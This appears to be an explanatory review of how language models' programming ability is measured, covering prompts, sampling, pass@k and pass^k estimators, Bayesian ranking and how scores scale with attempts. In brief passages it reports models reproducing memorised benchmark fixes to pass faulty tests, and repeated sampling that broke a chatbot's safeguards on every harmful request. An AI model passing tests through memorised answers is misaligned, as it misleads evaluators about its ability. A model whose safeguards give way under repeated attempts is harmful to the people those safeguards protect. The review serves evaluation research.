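# Measuring How Well Language Models Program: Prompts, Sampling and Whether the Results Are Representative

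## What a programming score depends on

A large language model is a program that predicts what text should follow a given piece of text. It can write programs on request because its training text includes a great deal of source code. Researchers, companies and teachers usually use a benchmark to measure how well it does this. A benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an agreed way of judging the answers. An evaluator gives each problem to the model, runs the code it returns, and publishes the share of problems solved.

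The resulting percentage is less stable than an exam mark. A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. The same model's score also varies with the evaluator's choices about how to word the request, how the software picks each word of the answer, which tools and how much computing to allow, and how many attempts to count. These choices are collectively called *elicitation*.

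### From a problem to a percentage

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the HumanEval benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. One of its problems, for example, asks for a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12. The prompt, the text the model receives, contains the first line of the function and a short description with three worked examples. Codex, the early OpenAI model tested in the paper, continued the file from there.

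Prompts for later chat models tend to include more. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, Zhang and Kothari (2025) gave six models 944 problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each prompt assigned the model the role of software developer, then gave the problem, an example, the permitted range of inputs, a code template to fill in, some test cases, and an instruction to return only code.

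The model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. Most of the randomness in a score comes from this draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the most likely token, which in principle removes all randomness.

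In the odd-numbers problem, a single token can determine whether the program is correct. Python counts list positions from zero, so a correct program keeps the positions where `i % 2 == 0`, adds the odd numbers there, 5 and 7, and returns 12. If the model draws `1` instead of that final `0`, the program checks 8 and 1, discards 8 because it is even, and returns 1. Each token also affects the ones drawn after it, so two answers with the same opening line can become quite different programs. Each complete program the model generates for a problem is called a *sample*.

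Next the evaluator has to extract the program from the output. Codex would keep writing functions if nothing stopped it, so Chen and colleagues cut the text off at the first new line that began with one of a few markers, such as the start of another function. Chat models often surround their code with explanations, which a script must remove. The evaluator then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage, and checks it against tests. HumanEval problems have an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem, though tests can miss errors.

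The last step is to average the results. Zhang and Kothari submitted one program per problem in each programming language and divided the number accepted by the number of problems. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks, gave each model three attempts at every task, calculated the share of attempts that passed on each task, and averaged those shares. Both methods estimate the same quantity, usually called pass@1, but three attempts per task give a steadier estimate than one. The average also depends on small rules that readers rarely see. For example, *sudo L7* leaves an attempt out of the average if no re-run yields a valid grade.

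### The success probability belongs to the whole procedure

A model's *success probability* on a problem, written p, is the share of its samples that would be correct if an evaluator kept sampling indefinitely without changing anything. For the largest Codex model, Chen and colleagues put p at 0.17 on the odd-numbers problem. It was 0.9 on a problem that only required adding one to every number in a list, and 0.005, or one correct program in 200, on a problem that required unscrambling a string whose characters another function had shuffled in groups of three.

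Averaging over problems hides this spread. Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval with one sample per problem. A model that always solved the same 47 of the 164 problems and no others would score about the same, and so would a model with a 28.8% chance of solving each problem per sample. With more samples, the first model would solve no additional problems, while the second would soon solve them all. Codex was between the two, producing at least one correct program for 70.2% of the problems with 100 samples per problem.

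The success probability p depends on the test setup as well as the model. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) fix the benchmark, the prompt, the method of sampling tokens, the resource limit, the rule for extracting the answer and the scorer before assigning each task a success probability. They call this probability "operational" because "changing a cap, parser, or scorer changes the quantity being measured". A cap is a limit on the model's output or computing, and a parser is the script that extracts the answer.

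A model's score can depend heavily on the script that extracts code from its answers. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) had eight fairly small open models translate programs from one language to another, then scored the translations under four extraction rules. When the script removed only the markers that chat models put around code, Codestral got 23.68% right and Dolphin-Mixtral 24.43%. When the script also tolerated stray explanations and missing markers, Codestral got 56.29% and Dolphin-Mixtral 27.53%. Changing the extraction rule therefore turned a near tie into a lead of almost 29 points for Codestral. Llama 3 scored 0.00% under a rule that assumed a strict format and 17.91% under the tolerant one.

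Those models often ignored formatting instructions, so the effect is probably smaller for current models that follow them. The effect also occurs outside translation. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) reports that Dream 7B initially scored around 8% below its published HumanEval result. The evaluation script had been ignoring any code that the model placed inside a formatted block, and extracting that code brought the gap below 2%.

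One response is to put every model through the same procedure. This holds the choices constant, but a shared rule can favour the models that happen to suit it, as the extraction results show. The other response is to give each model the set-up that suits it best. The *sudo L7* evaluators leaned towards this approach, running Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex (now the name of OpenAI's coding agent), and models such as Kimi and GLM in an open-source alternative. Each of these is a *harness*, the software around a model that supplies context and tools and determines when to stop. The resulting ranking compares pairs of model and harness. Neither approach isolates the model, and the better choice depends on whether the reader wants to compare models or choose a product.

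### HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified in 2026

Much of the research on sampling and prompting rests on two benchmarks that no longer separate the best models.

HumanEval consists of 164 short, self-contained Python problems. Chen and colleagues wrote them by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to existing problem sets were easy to find. The problems have been public since 2021, so writing them by hand no longer keeps them out of training data. By 2026, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), frontier models scored 95% or more, and most of the remaining errors came from faults in the dataset. HumanEval+, which has the same problems and many more tests, leaves little more room for improvement. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 95.24% on it, with a 95% confidence interval from 91.95 to 98.17, which is wider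 than the gap between the score and 100%. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, Kadam (2026) calls HumanEval+ likely contaminated, meaning that models have probably seen the problems or solutions in training, and keeps it only for comparison with earlier work. Researchers still use it for controlled comparisons, as in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of prompt wording that takes one greedy sample per problem.

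SWE-bench Verified is closer to a programmer's job. Each of its 500 tasks starts from a real issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The task counts as solved if the hidden tests that failed before the fix now pass and those that passed before still do.

*SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a typical way to test a model as an agent that takes many actions in a row. A simple harness lets the model run a command or edit a file, shows it the result, tells it how many tokens it has left, and repeats. Epoch blocks network access and deletes the later history of the project, which contains the human solution. It also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines. Chance affects such a run more than it affects writing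 a single short function, because each action changes what the model sees next. The evaluator's choices also have more influence. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its harness, environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly.

In the same month OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified set, which it had produced in 2024 by having engineers filter an older collection. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty grading and contamination as the reasons. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In one task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that all the frontier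 models it probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Contamination can also help a model pass faulty tests, since a model that has memorized the original fix can use the arbitrary name that the tests require.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them, so OpenAI judged about 82 tasks faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. These tasks still make the latest scores hard to interpret. Kadam reports a top score of 97.00% as of September 2026, which leaves 15 failures in 500. If the tests had not changed, the leading system passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. Better guesses about naming may explain some of those passes, but memory of the published fixes is another obvious possible explanation.

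OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Newer benchmarks change what counts as success. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change into their code. Maintainers wrote the tasks and criteria for their own projects, and a change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the first version, in which the task was to route all warnings in a C++ project through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each multi-line warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was correct, but the change failed because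 it would break if anyone later redirected the warnings. When version 2.0 launched in October 2026, the best score was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5.

A FrontierCode score also depends on the grading and on the model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it reasons before or while it answers. A language model judges some of the criteria, such as readability, so the grading can vary as well as the answer. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available effort level and published the average from the best level.

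### Three questions that one score cannot answer

People who look up a programming score may want to know how often a typical attempt succeeds, how consistently the model succeeds when it repeats a task, or what it can achieve with many attempts or better elicitation. A programmer who takes the first answer cares about the typical attempt. A company that runs the same job unattended every night needs consistency. A team with a good test suite can generate twenty programs and keep one that passes, even if the others fail.

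*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a separate figure for each, from a benchmark of code for engineering simulations. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of three correct | All three correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4 | 95.9 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0 | 87.6 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 65.9 |
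| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.8 | 87.6 | 68.2 |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash tie on a single attempt. Opus is ahead when one success in three attempts is enough, and Flash is ahead when all three must succeed. Differences of two or three points may be noise, but the differences between columns are not. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scores 71% or 96% depending on which success criterion is used.

The gap between solving a problem at least once and solving it every time also varies with the kind of work. On HumanEval+, *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 96.95% of the problems at least once in five attempts and 88.41% on all five. On the paper's own benchmark of multi-step business tasks, with twenty attempts, the corresponding figures were 91.12% and 30.62%. An agent with those results could fairly be described as highly capable or as unreliable, depending on which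 figure is reported.

The best performance a model can reach is the hardest of the three to measure, because someone may always find a better set-up. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* reports that running Claude Opus 5 in a simple agent harness raised its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts from 90.6% to 96.5%. The OpenHands harness raised that chance only to 91.2%, but it raised the chance of succeeding in all three attempts from 65.9% to 78.8%.

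## Estimating success within k attempts

Researchers were scoring program generators on several attempts before large language models could write useful code. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into C++. A translation model proposed up to 100 candidates for each line. A search procedure combined these into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination, and ran each program on public tests. The search stopped when a program passed or the budget of trials ran out, and the system then ran only the final program on the hidden tests. The main measure was the "success rate at B", the share of cases solved within B trials. Using the most probable translation of every line produced a correct program about 25% of the time, and searching with a budget of 100 trials raised the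 success rate to 44.7%.

Chen and colleagues credited this work when they adopted pass@k for Codex, but their measure is different. Trials in the *SPoC* search depend on each other because the procedure moves on from combinations that have failed, whereas Codex samples are drawn independently from the same model with the same prompt. The *SPoC* system also had to choose one program to submit using only the public tests. Pass@k requires no such choice, since a problem counts as solved if any of the k samples passes the tests that decide the score.

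For a single problem with success probability p, the chance that k independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems. We can't calculate it directly because p is unknown for each problem.

### Counting the draws that fail

An evaluator could generate k samples per problem and record whether any is correct, but this gives only one yes or no per problem, so the score is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 samples per problem, for values of k up to 100, and reused them to estimate the success rate.

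Suppose that c of the n samples for a problem are correct. Any group of k samples taken from the n is a fair example of what k attempts might have produced, so the evaluator can consider every possible group and ask what share of them contains a correct program. There are C(n, k) groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A group fails only if all its members come from the n − c wrong samples, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The estimate is therefore:

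pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k wrong samples, every group contains a correct one and the estimate is 1.

Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through a case with ten samples, three of them correct, and k = 5. Ten samples form 252 groups of five. The seven wrong samples form 21 groups of five, so 21 of the 252 groups, or one in twelve, contain no correct program. The estimate is therefore 1 − 1/12, or 0.917. Drawing the five samples one at a time gives the same answer. The first is wrong with probability 7/10. If every earlier draw was wrong, the probabilities for the next four are 6/9, 5/8, 4/7 and 3/6, and the product of all five is 1/12. Software usually multiplies fractions in a similar way because the number of groups soon becomes unmanageable. For example, C(200, 100) has 59 digits.

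This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. The five attempts in each group are independent, so the chance that all five fail is exactly (1 − p)^5. The average over groups has the same expected value, however many samples the evaluator has drawn.

The groups overlap heavily, so 252 groups from ten samples provide far less information than 252 fresh sets of five. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the exact variance of the estimate from the number of samples that two random groups share. For a problem with p = 0.3 and k = 5, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.37 with five samples and 0.21 with ten. Averaging over many problems reduces both figures. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing at least two to four times as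 many samples as k.

### Why the obvious formula comes out too low

A shorter calculation uses the observed success rate, three correct samples out of ten, as the value of p in the definition. The result is 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832, well below 0.917. This formula is equivalent to drawing five samples from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw. The same wrong program can therefore be drawn twice, although a real second attempt would have been a new program.

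The plug-in estimate is too low on average because 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. With p = 0.5, two samples and k = 2, for example, the true value is 0.75. The plug-in gives 0 when neither sample is correct (probability 0.25), 0.75 when one is correct (probability 0.5) and 1 when both are (probability 0.25), which averages to 0.625. The counting estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same three cases, which averages to 0.75.

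With ten samples, k = 5 and a true p of 0.3, the true chance of success within five attempts is 0.832. Over many batches, the plug-in estimator averages about 0.76 and the counting estimator averages 0.832. The counting estimator can still be further off in a single batch. If exactly three of the ten samples are correct, it gives 0.917, while the plug-in gives 0.832. The counting estimator's errors cancel in a benchmark score, which averages over many problems.

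The bias shrinks as n grows, so an evaluator who draws more samples would tend to report a better score for the same model. Chen and colleagues found that the bias did not fully disappear even when n was more than five times k.

### Three problems and four scores

Chen and colleagues published success probabilities for three HumanEval problems, which show how differently the measures can describe one model. The table treats those probabilities as exact and adds pass^10, the chance that ten samples are all correct.

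| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add one to every number | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.349 |
| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Unscramble a string | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The pass@1 of 0.36 is an average that doesn't match Codex's success rate on any of the three problems. Codex nearly always solves one of them and usually fails the other two. At k = 10 the average is 0.63, but almost all of it comes from two problems, and the 0.17 problem scores nearly as high as the 0.9 problem. By k = 100 those two scores are indistinguishable, although a programmer who takes the first answer would succeed five times as often on one problem as on the other. The pass@100 of 0.80 also includes a 39% chance of solving a problem that Codex gets right once in 200 samples.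 The pass^10 of 0.12 comes entirely from the easiest problem. The other two both score close to zero, even though Codex solves one about one time in six and the other almost never.

The order of the calculation also matters. Putting the average success probability of 0.36 into the formula for ten attempts gives 0.99, far above the correct 0.63, because retries help least on the problems with the lowest probabilities. The same shortcut gives less than 0.0001 for pass^10 instead of 0.12. Milletarì and Kundu therefore tell evaluators to compute the measure for each task and then average the results.

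### When every attempt has to succeed

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, read "pass hat k", in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer service agents. The agent talks to a customer of an online shop or an airline, played by another language model, and uses software tools to look up and change orders or bookings. It must also follow the company's written policy. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything required. Retries are little use here because mistakes, such as wrongly cancelling a flight, take effect immediately. A company also needs the agent to handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task several times, with the simulated customer wording the request differently each time.

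For one task, pass^k is p^k. The estimator uses the same counting argument as before but counts the groups made up entirely of successes, which gives C(c, k) / C(n, k). With three successes in ten trials and k = 2, three of the 45 pairs qualify, so the estimate is 0.067. With k = 5 the estimate is 0, because three successes cannot fill a group of five. At k = 1, pass^k and pass@k are equal.

GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The two figures together, though neither alone, imply that GPT-4o handled some of the tasks almost every time and others rarely.

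Coding agents show a similar drop. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which ran three trials per task for each combination of model and agent software, reports that scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, computed both measures from ten runs on each of 500 tasks and described pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what an agent can do. The bound becomes more pessimistic as k grows. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a pass^10 of 0.35 and a pass^100 of almost zero, so a pass^k score is hard to interpret without knowing k.

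The plug-in version, (c/n)^k, is too high on average because p^k is convex in p. The bias is largest when k equals the number of trials. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, the counting estimator gives a pass^20 of 0, since the only group of 20 includes the failure. The plug-in version gives 0.95^20, or about 0.36.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the plug-in estimator for its pass^20 figures, with twenty attempts per task. GPT-5.4's pass^20 of 30.62% on the business tasks must therefore be higher than the share of tasks it solved in all twenty attempts. This upward bias probably does not explain the large differences between models. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but a pass^20 of only 17.60%, while Claude Opus 5 led on pass^20 with 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20, at 46.89%, close enough to Opus that a different estimator could reverse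 their order.

### What the formulas take for granted

Both estimators assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that one attempt does not affect another. This assumption fails when a model is given the error message from its last program, or when an agent starts in a folder that still contains files from its previous run. Letting a model repair its own mistakes is sensible, but the whole sequence of repairs then counts as one attempt, with its own success probability.

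All n samples must also be drawn with the same settings. Pooling samples from two prompts gives an estimate for a mixture that nobody may ever use. Published curves can mix settings without readers noticing. Chen and colleagues picked the best temperature separately for each k, so their pass@1 and pass@100 for the same model can come from different temperatures.

Finally, the formula is undefined when k is larger than n, because it requires choosing k samples from the n available. Testing on more problems doesn't supply the missing information. With one sample per problem, for example, a model that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest can't be distinguished from one with an even chance on every problem, even over a million problems. Yet their pass@2 scores are 50% and 75%. Singh and Singh proved that for every n and any k above n, two different distributions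 of success probabilities can produce identical counts but different values of pass@k. Forecasts for k above n therefore depend on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across problems.

When none of the samples for a problem are correct, the estimator gives 0 for every k within range, and the usual estimate of its standard error is also 0, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. The model may still be able to solve the problem. With p = 0.005, as on the string problem, 200 samples would all fail 37% of the time.

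### Unit tests are not attempts

The independence assumption fails completely if an evaluator puts the wrong numbers into the formula. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that sets n to the number of unit tests for a single program and c to the number of tests it passes. Unit tests are small checks of a program's behavior, and because they all run on the same program, their results give no information about what a second program would have been like.

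Jiang and colleagues compare two submissions that each pass 40% of their tests, so both are incorrect under the usual rule that a program must pass every test. The first passes 4 of 10. With k = 5, the formula gives it 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252, or 0.976. The second passes 2 of 5. It fails only three tests, too few to fill a group of five, so the formula gives it 1.000. Both submissions look almost perfect, and the one with the smaller test suite scores higher.

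The paper also reports that the error inflated scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those figures come from a script that simulated 240 results (eight runs by each of three agents on each of ten tasks) by drawing a skill level at random and adding noise. Two of the simulated agents are called "claude-code" and "codex", but the experiment tested no real products. The size of the inflation depends on how the script generated the results, particularly how often a simulated program passed many but not nearly all of its tests. Jiang and colleagues attribute the mistake to "current practice", but they demonstrate it only in their own framework, CodeBench, so how common it is elsewhere is unknown.

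They did run a small test on real tasks, in which Claude Code made one attempt at each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved one. On average, its changes passed 80% of the hidden tests. One failed change passed 644 of 646 because nearly all the tests checked that existing features still worked. The two it failed were the tests for the actual fix. Five tasks from one project cannot establish the typical gap between the share of tests passed and the share of tasks solved, but they show why the first cannot stand in for the second.

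The proposed correction, "reliability@k", sets n to the number of independent runs and c to the number of fully successful ones. This is pass@k as Chen and colleagues defined it. The calculation is right, but the name is misleading because the formula still measures the chance of at least one success in k runs. In a further experiment with real models, an agent based on GPT-4o scored a reliability@5 of 1.000 on ten tasks with eight runs each. An agent that failed four of the eight runs on every task would get the same score, because any five of those runs would include at least one success. Pass^k or pass@1 would reveal these failures.

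### A Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues against using pass@k, at least for ranking models, because it gives unstable rankings when samples are few and no simple way to tell whether a gap between two models is real. The paper proposes estimating the success probability directly and reporting a range with it.

The method starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before any testing. The standard prior is uniform, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After c successes in n trials, the updated distribution, called the posterior, has a mean of (c + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes in ten trials give a mean of 4/12, or 0.33, and a 95% credible interval from 0.11 to 0.61, meaning there is a 95% probability that p lies in that range, given the prior and the results. Ten failures in ten trials give a mean of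 0.08 instead of 0, with a 95% probability that p is below 0.24. The model's overall score is the average of the posterior means over all the questions. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when the intervals of two models overlap. The method can also handle partial credit.

They ranked 11 models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 trials per question, and resampled the trials to see how many a ranking needed before it matched the full 80-trial ranking and kept matching it. On problems from HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students, the Bayesian ranking needed about 44 trials on average and the best version of pass@k about 70. On the Brown University contest, the figures were 27 and 49. On the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, the Bayesian ranking still had not stabilized after 80 trials.

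These results are weaker evidence against pass@k than they look. The 80-trial ranking used as the correct answer was a ranking by average accuracy. With a uniform prior and equal numbers of trials, the Bayesian score puts models in the same order as average accuracy, which is pass@1. The experiment therefore shows that average accuracy over a few trials predicts average accuracy over many trials better than pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8 does. A model that ranks higher on pass@8 than on pass@1 may be better at finding a solution in eight attempts, but its higher rank would count as an error here. The simulations with known true probabilities have the same limitation, because they also used the average probability as the correct answer.

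The interval is the more useful contribution, although pass@k now has an equivalent. Hariri and colleagues complained that the variance of pass@k had no closed formula, but Milletarì and Kundu have since supplied one. On hard benchmarks, the uniform prior can make scores and their intervals misleading, though it doesn't affect rankings. If a model fails all ten attempts on each of 100 problems, the Bayesian formulas give it an average success probability of 8.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The prior in effect assumes that the model solves half of such problems, and ten failures per problem do not fully overcome that assumption. Priors based on earlier results could help. In the simulations, a few trials from an older version of a model improved early rankings of the new version, but too many hindered them.

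*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, a follow-up by Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models and the same four competitions. With all 120 questions pooled and one trial per question, the best methods had an average rank correlation of 0.865 with the 80-trial ranking, which corresponds to putting roughly 93% of pairs of models in the right order. Average accuracy was among those best methods, so more elaborate ones, including chess-style ratings and voting rules, did no better. Using one greedy answer per question as a prior reduced the variability of single-trial rankings by 16% to 52%. On the pooled questions, though, it lowered the correlation to 0.786, because the models ranked differently on greedy answers than on sampled ones.

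Average accuracy with an interval is therefore the better choice for ranking models by their typical performance. Pass@k is still useful for deciding whether extra attempts are worthwhile when something can check the results. It can also show what kind of improvement a model has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4% in the banking scenario and also improved in the other four scenarios, but pass@20 over all the tasks hardly changed. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, which average accuracy alone could not have distinguished from learning to solve new ones.

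## How scores rise with more attempts

With 100 attempts per problem instead of one, Codex's score on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 70.2%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar rise, from 37.7% to 77.5%, in Codex-S, a version further trained on correct standalone functions. GPT-J, a weaker open model half the size of Codex, also rose, from 11.6% to 27.7%, so it solved about as many problems with 100 attempts as Codex did with one.

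### Up to ten thousand attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the number of attempts much further, to 10,000 per problem on most of their benchmarks. Their coding results came from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller collection of real GitHub issues in which each fix changes a single file, and CodeContests, a set of problems from programming competitions.

Each attempt on SWE-bench Lite was a complete agent run, so the experiment stopped at 250 attempts per issue. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. This comparison favors the weaker model because an issue counted as solved if any of its 250 attempts passed the hidden tests, and a developer with an unfixed bug doesn't usually have those tests.

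A few attempts from a cheap model could also solve more issues, for less money, than one attempt from an expensive model. With the same agent software, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, and one with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. Small models did not have the same advantage on CodeContests, where Llama-3-70B almost always solved more problems than Llama-3-8B for the same amount of computing, even though the smaller model could make many more attempts.

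Results on CodeContests also show that weak models can look alike on a single attempt but differ widely over many. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none even with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on less code.

Within a family of models, the curves of score against the logarithm of the number of attempts had a similar shape. A larger model's curve was roughly a smaller model's curve shifted to the left. The larger model therefore needed fewer attempts to reach a given score, but both needed about the same multiple of attempts to go from that score to a higher one.

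Current models score so high on their first attempt at many benchmarks that extra attempts add less. Gemini 4 Argon rose from 82% to 96% within three attempts on the engineering simulation benchmark described earlier, leaving at most 4 points to gain. Large numbers of attempts are still common in tests of base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports results on Codeforces contest problems using many independent samples per problem, because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between samples. If a model formats its answer properly only one time in ten, its chance of success on each attempt is a tenth of what it would otherwise be, but allowing many attempts largely makes up for this.

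### Why the average improves slowly

On a single problem, the failure rate (1 − p)^k shrinks exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.5, ten attempts all fail about once in a thousand times. The average over a benchmark usually falls far more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that they could often describe it with a power law, in which multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the quantity by the same factor. (They fitted the law to the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is nearly equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.)

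*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained how exponential curves for individual problems can average out to a power law. Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most of the problems with p well above 1/k, so the unsolved ones are mainly those with p below about 1/k. The failure rate therefore depends on how many problems have p that close to zero. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a thousandth of the problems have p below 0.001, and about a thousandth remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

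The exact argument starts from the average failure rate, where f(p) is the density of problems with success probability p:

failure(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is negligible except where p is small, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b − 1) there, for some positive constants C and b. Substituting z = pk takes a factor of k^(−b) outside the integral and leaves (1 − z/k)^k inside it, which approaches e^(−z) as k grows. The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), a fixed number for any given b, and the result is:

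failure(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

A smaller b means that more problems are near zero and the decline is slower. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero.

The table shows average failure rates for three imaginary benchmarks with many problems. All three have a pass@1 of 50%. In the last column, p follows a U-shaped distribution with most problems either very easy or very hard, which gives b = 0.5.

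| Attempts | p = 0.5 on every problem | p spread evenly (b = 1) | p mostly near 0 or 1 (b = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.176 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−31 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | below 10^−300 | 0.001 | 0.018 |

Going from 10 attempts to 1,000 cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 90 in the even case but by only about 10 in the U-shaped case.

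To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used records of Pythia models solving 128 mathematics problems and of attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. On each individual problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as expected. The average failure rates followed power laws except for one chatbot, a version of Llama 3, whose safeguards failed on every request within the sampling budget. With no group of very hard requests to slow the decline, its average fell faster than a power law.

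None of these records involved code, although the mathematics applies to any task with independent attempts. On a real benchmark, which has a finite number of problems, the power law can hold only over some range of k. Once k is large enough that nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest problem, the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for a single problem. If some problems have p = 0, the failure rate levels off above zero instead.

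Scores can rise slowly with more attempts. In Singh and Singh's reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' published data, Llama-3-70B had a pass@16 of 15.8% and a pass@1000 of 28.7% on CodeContests, so the score less than doubled with more than sixty times as many attempts. After 10,000 attempts, 87 of the 140 problems still had no correct solution.

The slow decline also affects how to divide a fixed budget of attempts among many problems. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) analyzed working on one problem until a program passes and then moving to the next. If b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed per problem is infinite in their model, because a few problems use up almost all the attempts. The number of problems solved then grows only as the budget raised to the power b, so with b = 0.5, solving twice as many problems takes four times as many attempts.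 They proved that it is better to try each unsolved problem once, drop those that are solved, and repeat. This order doesn't change any problem's p, but it keeps hard problems from delaying attempts at easy ones. In tests on HumanEval and SWE-bench Lite, it reached a given number of solved problems with substantially fewer attempts.

### Forecasting beyond the samples taken

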